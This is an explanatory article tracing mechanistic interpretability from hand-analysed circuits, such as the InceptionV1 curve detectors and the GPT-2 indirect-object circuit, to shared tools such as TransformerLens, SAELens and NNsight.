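# From hand-analysed circuits to shared tools in mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026

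## What researchers look for inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Engineers write the training procedure but not the algorithm the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Behavioural testing checks which outputs a model gives for particular inputs, while mechanistic researchers study the internal calculations that lead from one to the other.

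Around 2020, a result in this field usually came from a small group studying one network by hand, sometimes one neuron at a time. By 2026, much of the work uses public software and public collections of trained components. The two periods share a vocabulary that mostly dates from 2020 to 2022.

### Transformers

Most networks that researchers now study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *PatchLens*, a paper describing a browser tool for teaching these ideas to non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers modifies that vector step by step. A final calculation turns the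 vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

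$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore examine what each term in the sum contributed to the prediction.

Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output, each moving information from one token position to another. To continue "The Colosseum is in the city of", the network needs information about the Colosseum at the final token, "of", and only attention can bring it there. Inside each head, one calculation determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and a separate one determines what it copies from them.

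Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The numbers in the wider list are the neurons. An activation is the list of numbers that any part of the network, whether a head, an MLP layer or the stream itself, produces for a given input.

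The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and Nanda's group calculated that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all their output has to pass through that stream.

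### Features, circuits and universality

In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out working principles for studying circuits. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative, and took most of their examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

The first claim is that features are the fundamental units of a neural network and correspond to directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, for example 0.8 of one neuron plus 0.6 of another. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation onto its direction. A single neuron also counts as a direction, and many features in the early layers of InceptionV1 line up with single neurons.

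The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can read algorithms off those weights. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining earlier features for windows at the top of a region with features for wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues liked such findings because they can be refuted, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. In work on language models, the parts of a circuit are often whole attention heads or MLP layers, and "circuit" now means a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

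The third claim, universality, holds that similar features and circuits form in different models. The authors admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, since they had seen only curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several vision networks. If the claim held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and reuse it, but if it failed, they would have to start again with every important new model.

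None of the three has become established fact. Barez and colleagues treat linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples in which networks represent things nonlinearly. On universality, they distinguish the claim that algorithms recur across models from the stronger claim that the internal representations themselves converge. The first has fair support. The second has less, and some of the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. The word "feature" also lacks an agreed definition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define it as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human could name it. Barez and colleagues instead tie it to a concept and require that it have a causal effect on behaviour. Something can meet one definition but not the other, so a count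 of "features found" depends on the definition used.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues reported one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. If every neuron stood for one property, interpretation would be slow but simple, because researchers could label the neurons and then trace the connections. Polysemantic neurons make this harder because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one weight stands for 25 possible relations.

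The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Olah's group had already seen what looked like an example in InceptionV1, where one layer contained a neuron that specifically detected cars and the next layer spread the car signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a picture, so later layers can usually still distinguish the two.

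In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to analyse completely. Their model takes a list of feature values $x$, compresses it to a shorter list $h = Wx$, and approximates the original as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. Training penalises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. The obvious solution gives A and B a dimension each and drops C. The alternative is to place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The overlap between any two unit vectors at that angle is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Let each feature be either absent (0) or fully present (1), and set the constant $b$ to zero:

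| Features present | Recovered values before ReLU (A, B, C) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

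Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 95% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with about 0.05 for the solution that drops C. If each feature were present half the time, the three-way arrangement would be worse. Sparsity, the rarity of each feature, is therefore central to the theory. Elhage and colleagues give the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. In their trained models with five features in two dimensions, the features formed a regular pentagon.

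The triangle also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. If the two dimensions are two neurons and A points straight up, the vertical neuron changes with all three features and the horizontal one changes with both B and C. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although each feature still has a definite direction.

The authors said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and later evidence has not settled the question. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so could other causes. Bereska and Gavves list two. Features might sit at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, or noise during training might encourage a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every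 feature. Superposition has still shaped the tools researchers build, including the sparse autoencoder, a small network designed to undo it by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

### Patching, probing and steering

After finding a candidate feature or circuit, researchers still need to show that the network uses it. Activation patching tests this by replacing an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and measuring the effect on the output. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information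 about the landmark. Repeating the swap for each layer shows which layers carry this information.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a part C works only when A and B both work, restoring either A or B alone achieves nothing because the other is still broken, so the first test misses both while the second finds them. If either A or B were enough for C to work, the first test would find both and the second would miss them. Patching also misses parts that handle whatever the two prompts have in common. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both in English, so the swap will not find the parts that deal with English.

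A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains, with labelled examples, on a model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to measure how easily a straight boundary separates the classes at each layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a baseline probe that multiplies the activation at each token by a learned list of weights and averages the scores over the text, which takes little compute. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers need an intervention such as patching.

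A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a common way to compute one, which is to take the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over examples that do not. Researchers then multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it while the model runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this step and examines why the results vary. Researchers have found, for example, a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues point out that changing refusals this way does not prove that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

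### Bespoke studies and shared methods

Anyone may use these general techniques, but a study that uses them can still be bespoke, meaning that the researchers choose the steps to suit one behaviour. For example, a good model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". To find the parts responsible by patching, researchers need a second sentence for comparison, and Heimersheim and Nanda list several. Changing the names while keeping the grammar locates where the model represents the names, while exchanging the roles of John and Mary locates something else. Researchers must also choose which parts to patch, in which direction, and what number to report. An expert can make all of these choices well and learn something true, but a group studying another behaviour will have to make them all again, and the two results will have no common scale.

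A shared method is a procedure that people other than its inventors can run, with public code, public trained artefacts and an agreed measure of success. Trained artefacts are components, such as a sparse autoencoder for a particular model, that others can download instead of using computing power to train their own. The measure of success tends to be the hardest part to supply. For circuits, one candidate is faithfulness, which is how far the proposed circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Another option is performance on a downstream task that people can state and score without reference to interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. By this definition, activation patching was a widely known idea well before it became a shared method.

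In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked consensus on what to study, which methods to use, and how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, where a claim about a small circuit is good if it survives attempts to falsify it. That standard suits careful work by hand, but it offers no quick way to compare a hundred circuits that a program has proposed.

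People with access to a tool may still use it badly. Before building their browser tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a notebook for reading a model's intermediate activations as tokens. Of the ten who finished, nine found hints of interesting behaviour using their own prompts, but the participants struggled to design experiments that support a general conclusion. Professional researchers know the pitfalls better, but they work with larger models and more elaborate tools, and an error in a public artefact or benchmark can affect every study that relies on it.

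The cases from 2020 to 2026 therefore bear on two questions. The first is how long it took, once a group had produced a kind of finding by hand, for outsiders to produce the same kind with public tools. The second is how far anyone can trust those tools' results.

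## Circuits analysed by hand

### Ten neurons for curves

In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed that a group of neurons in InceptionV1 responded to curved edges, each at a different angle. His colleague Nick Cammarata greatly extended the early experiments, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is devoted to ten of these neurons, all in layer 3b. The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent anything meaningful. Most accepted that neurons near the input detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect eyes or cars. Curves fall between the two, and a program can draw as many test curves as needed.

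"Curve Detectors" aims to show that a group of neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them. It also aims to show that colour, texture and radius have little effect on the neurons' response, that the neurons don't also respond to something unrelated, and that together they cover every angle. Most of the manual work was on a single neuron, 3b:379.

The analysis of curve neurons began with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. This always produced curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the images are causal evidence that curves make these neurons fire. However, the method finds only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

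To check the weaker responses, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each one. His labels matched the activations well. The strongest responses came from clear curves, the weaker ones from flat or slightly misaligned curves, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees out of alignment.

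The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so most of the images that Cammarata would have labelled as curves probably produce a weak response or none. He and his co-authors partly blame labelling error for this. After labelling hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could not always tell whether a faint curve was there. Instead of the usual accuracy statistics, they weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. They attribute the rest to mislabelled images and misfires. That is plausible, but the 55% figure alone would not rule out that the neuron also detects something else.

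Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 are of clocks, so the neuron could have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the neuron. These products, plus a constant, add up to the neuron's value before ReLU, so they show which parts of the picture drove the response. The neuron was responding to curves, including faint ones in images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated.

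Computer-drawn curves gave cleaner evidence than photographs. Some raised the activation 24 standard deviations above its average over the photographs, and sharp angles had less effect than smooth arcs. Rotating a photograph of a curve made one neuron's response fade as the next one's grew. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

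### Reading the weights and rebuilding the detector

The network's weights show how it computes the response. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A 5×5 grid connects each simpler curve detector in the previous layer to each detector in 3b. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors with the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve. The later neuron fires when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. When the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing that way suppresses the response.

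The pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the detector, so anyone who understands one of the ten detectors largely understands the others. This saves a great deal of work, because the circuit has around 50,000 weights. The network computes these connections in two stages with a ReLU between them, but the researchers approximated them by multiplying the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU were absent. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

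In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked their explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found. They then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the responses of the artificial neurons approximated those of the originals. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably produce detectors that do not work. However, the artificial detectors performed less well than the originals on colour and texture, and their success does not show that the unexplained weights in InceptionV1 do nothing.

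The study also missed some curve detectors. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of angles, which the authors partly attributed to other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these early layers and found more curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. The original project had mainly studied single neurons, and polysemantic neurons had hindered this work.

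Cammarata and Olah's group expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it. Each article had six authors, and two and a half years passed between Olah's first prototypes and the publication of *Curve Circuits*. The group acknowledged that this much effort might seem worrying if the aim is to understand whole networks. They said that they had grasped the basics at first glance and spent the months on depth and rigour. They also pointed out that a public website, OpenAI Microscope, let anyone see within seconds a neuron's feature visualisation and the images that activated it most strongly.

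Interpretation could still be subjective, and the researchers offered neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, as an example. They preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, because the images that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Without those images, it looks like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles.

### A task for GPT-2 small

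Reading weights directly is harder in language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes this difficulty to superposition. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mostly worked with activations instead. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and treated whole heads as the parts of their circuit.

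Their task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates, with the names in both orders, using 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

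They scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before the last step converts scores into probabilities. For this sentence,

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow. The measure excludes those words, so the resulting circuit explains how the model favours one name over the other, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

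### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters but not how. If a researcher replaces the output of a head in layer 5, every later head that reads from the residual stream may change too, and the final result combines the effects of all these routes. The team devised path patching to isolate the direct route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. The receiver is either an input of some later head or the end of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

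Each original sentence has a comparison sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Fix every attention head at its saved output from the original, except the sender, which gets its output from the comparison sentence.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLP layers recalculate. The other heads cannot react, so the sender's change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
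4. Record the value that the receiver would have had.
5. Run the original sentence a last time with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recalculate, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means the sender passes the receiver something needed for the task. The team averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

They started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the logits. Three raised the logit difference, and they found that these heads, which they called name movers, mostly attend to "Mary", meaning that the heads draw information from that position, and copy that name. To test the copying, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than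 20% for an average head.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend more to Mary than to John. A head computes a query at the position that receives information, compares it with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads that reduce their attention to John. Patching into the values of those four identified earlier heads that detect the repetition, and going one step further back identified the heads that those rely on. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

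| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
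| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are disabled |

The last group was a surprise. When the researchers disabled all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over the comparison sentences, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers guessed that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test the idea. Their suggestion that the negative name movers may help the model avoid being confidently wrong is also speculation.

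### A patching calculation

The S-inhibition heads pass on which name occurs twice (the token signal) and where that name first occurs (the position signal). Ordinary activation patching separated the two signals, using source sentences that change one and keep the other.

In one example, the original sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source sentence swaps the first two names to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the repeated name in both, so the token signal is the same. His name first appears in the second slot in the original but in the first slot in the source, so the source's position signal is wrong for the original. The researcher saves the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads on the source sentence, runs the model on the original with those outputs substituted, and reads the logits.

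Averaged over many such pairs, the logit difference falls from 3.55 to −0.99. "Mary" had been about 35 times as probable as "John", but now "John" is about 2.7 times as probable. The misplaced signal directs the name movers away from the first slot, where Mary appears in the original sentence.

With other source sentences the team measured all six combinations and found that a simple sum describes them fairly well:

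$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated name.

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
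| Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Inverted | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Few people would have guessed this from the simple procedure that solves the task, which does not use position.

### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by its average.

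A circuit is faithful if its performance is close to the full model's. Here the two differed by 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's performance. But a cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer of the early heads, scored about as well. A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the components the model uses, if they duplicate the ones it includes.

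Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. For any set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, removing $K$ should harm the circuit and the model equally, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. If the circuit lacked the backup heads, for example, removing the name movers would cripple it while the model carried on almost as before. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, far too many to try. The authors sampled sets at random and removed whole groups, and the circuit passed. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up a set by repeatedly adding the head that does the most damage to the score. It found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the authors could not say what the circuit was missing. On this search the full circuit did no better than the crude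 one.

Minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, for example, the circuit still has a logit difference of 1.01. Removing head 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24, a drop of 0.77, or 22% of the full model's logit difference. Every head met the criterion, but some did so only narrowly, with heads 9.0 and 11.9 each contributing about 1%.

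The circuit does well on faithfulness and minimality but fails the hardest completeness test. Later work raised doubts about faithfulness scores, though the original paper had already shown that such a score alone cannot establish an explanation.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a prediction based on its circuit. If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The paper concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

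### Where judgement came in

Five people at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley wrote the paper. They left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads "due to time constraints". Several of their decisions could have gone differently. They kept eight backup heads because those exceeded a 2% threshold, which they called arbitrary. They replaced the outputs of disabled heads with averages because setting them to zero gave noisy results. They took these averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages from the task's own sentences would still have contained the information that a name occurs twice.

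The researchers' biggest choice was to leave the MLP layers out of their analysis. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Those layers are clearly necessary, but the circuit doesn't explain what they do. The seven group names can make the paper's account seem more complete than it is.

### What had to be done again

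The study of GPT-2 used none of the curve study's tools. The curve team read weights between image neurons, while the GPT-2 team rerouted activations between attention heads. Even within InceptionV1, drawn curves are no use for studying a dog-head detector. Olah and colleagues suggested rendering dog heads from a 3D model instead, and acknowledged that some of their techniques take a lot of effort for more abstract features.

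A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, raised doubts about whether the GPT-2 result would carry over. Wang's team again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names, and the team suspected more complex behaviour. To extend the explanation, they would have had to trace that model's circuit as well.

Analysing a new behaviour took the same manual work. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* studies how a much smaller model completes docstrings, the text that documents a function in code. The researchers could reuse the idea of tracing attention heads, but they needed new prompts and had to work out from scratch what each head does. Their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, and they still had leads to follow up.

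### The case for close study

The strength of this work is that it showed people what evidence to look for. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors, from feature visualisation to the hand-built copy, none of them specific to curves. With some adjustment, they used all seven on neurons that detect a blurred area next to a finely detailed one, a feature nobody had predicted.

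Wang and colleagues compared their task to the model organisms of biology, species that researchers study closely to learn about others. The comparison holds up reasonably well. Backup heads can take over when another head is disabled, so a part may be important even if disabling it changes nothing. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated text, but here their output marks a position, so a part's usual role does not settle what it does in a new case. Other teams can test these hypotheses in other models, even if the list of 26 heads is of no use there.

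Researchers later wrote software to automate the backward search, which is regular enough to allow it, and the library TransformerLens made patching routine. The circuit itself became a reference for newer methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applied sparse features to the same task in GPT-2 small, partly because the results could be compared with the known heads. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. This is not comparable with the 99.3% from 2022, which measures only how often one name scores higher than the other.

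However, this circuit is now well known, and an automated agent that reports it may be repeating what it read in training. A match with the 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that the agent can analyse a network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. The account describes the name movers correctly but says the S-inhibition heads lower the repeated name's score directly, whereas Wang's team found that they steer the name movers' attention away from that name. It also wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, another AI company.

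## TransformerLens and the common code libraries

Neel Nanda wrote a library in 2022 that he later renamed TransformerLens. He based its core features on a private tool at Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability. Redwood Research's copy of the library, *Easy Transformer*, contains the notebooks behind Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit, including their completeness and minimality tests.

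### Garcon, a private tool

To read or change an activation, researchers have to run their own code during the model's calculation. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, allows this through hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to parts of a network. Whenever the calculation reaches a part with a hook, PyTorch passes the activation to the function, which can save it or return a replacement.

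Hooks work well for a model that fits on one computer, but there was no obvious way to use them in a notebook on a model spread over several machines. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described Anthropic's solution. A researcher starts a server that holds the model, connects to it from a notebook, and attaches functions to named points such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The functions run on the server, so only their results need to be sent back. For example, a function can find the text that activates each neuron most strongly by keeping a running top ten while millions of examples pass through the model.

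Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, and Anthropic's team came to use it for nearly all its interpretability work. But the code depended on the company's infrastructure, so Anthropic gave other laboratories only a description of it and an offer to talk.

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda became frustrated with the public tools. He explains in the TransformerLens README that there was good software for training and using models but very little for examining their internals. In the library's early documentation, he wrote that he wanted the shortest possible gap between an idea for an experiment and its result. He also wanted people outside large companies to be able to work on small models in a free online notebook.

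### A patching experiment in a few lines

Nanda's library had its own implementation of the transformer, with a named hook point at each site that researchers commonly study. For example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` holds the residual stream entering layer 8, and `blocks.8.attn.hook_pattern` holds how strongly each head in that layer attends to each position. The names are the same for every model the library supports.

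Two functions cover most experiments. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns its logits together with the activation cache, a dictionary that stores the activations under their hook names. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached at chosen sites. In simplified code, a patching experiment on the indirect object task looks like this:

```
original = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
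source   = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
```

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)

for layer in 0 to 11:
    site = "blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_pre"

    function swap(activation):
        activation[last token] = cache[site][last token]
        return activation

    logits = model.run_with_hooks(original, attach swap at site)
    print(layer, logits["Mary"] - logits["John"])
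```

Each pass through the loop replaces the residual stream at the final "to" with its value from the other sentence. At layer 0 the swap changes nothing, because both sentences end in the same word and no attention head has yet moved information to that position. If the 2022 circuit is right, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John" once the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 have written to that position. To test the MLP layers instead, the researcher changes only the site name.

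Researchers still have to design the experiment, but with the library they no longer have to find the right line in each model's code and write a hook for it.

### Rewritten weights

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens also changed a model's weights on loading, to make them easier to analyse. One change concerned layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many transformers apply before an attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream. The step subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread, giving $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number $g$ and adds another learned number $b$. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds $c$, the library can combine the learned parts in advance:

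$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) + c = W'\hat{x} + c', \quad \text{where } W' = W\,\text{diag}(g) \text{ and } c' = Wb + c.$$

For instance, if $g$ doubles an entry and $W$ triples it, the combined weight is 6. Researchers call this "folding in" the layer normalisation. The matrix $W'$ then shows the full effect of each entry of $\hat{x}$, with no separate multipliers to track.

The library also removed the mean from whatever each layer writes to the residual stream, since the normalisation would subtract it anyway, and shifted all the logits for a position by the same amount. These steps change the activations but not the probabilities, so the same hook name can give different numbers depending on whether the library has processed the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one version may work badly on the other.

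### Hook names as shared addresses

A trained SAE is of little use to someone who does not know which activations it expects. SAELens, a library associated with Joseph Bloom, solves this by asking for two labels: a release, which identifies a published set of SAEs, and an identifier for one SAE within it. In many releases this identifier is simply a TransformerLens hook name. For example, a user can load one for GPT-2 small with

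```
SAE.from_pretrained(release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
                    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")
```

The second label also specifies where in the model the SAE belongs. The user can pass the same string to the activation cache, feed the activations it returns to the SAE and see which latents activate. Two groups can therefore apply the same SAE at the same site without contacting each other.

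TransformerLens briefly included code for inserting SAEs into a running model. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer who began maintaining the library around the 2.0 release in 2024, announced the code's removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens.

### NNsight, pyvene and Mishax

Nanda's approach required someone to rewrite each new kind of model inside TransformerLens, but other groups left the original code in place. Most open language models are available through Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights and publishes the Transformers library for running them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presented a library that works directly on the models as implemented in Transformers, and on other PyTorch networks.

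In NNsight, a researcher writes ordinary PyTorch commands inside a marked block. The library records them as an intervention graph, which specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. It then runs the graph together with the model. The graph cannot contain loops, so a researcher cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.

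Because the graph is data, a researcher can save it as a file or send it to another computer. Adding `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service supported by the US National Science Foundation that keeps large models loaded for many users at once. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote execution saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Their pilot programme included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too large for one graphics card.

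Garcon also ran experiments remotely, but it accepted arbitrary Python code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues regard this as unsafe for shared models and say that each Garcon user needs a separate copy, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that several people could share a server. Coworkers at one company can trust each other to run safe code, which the operators of a public service cannot assume of their users.

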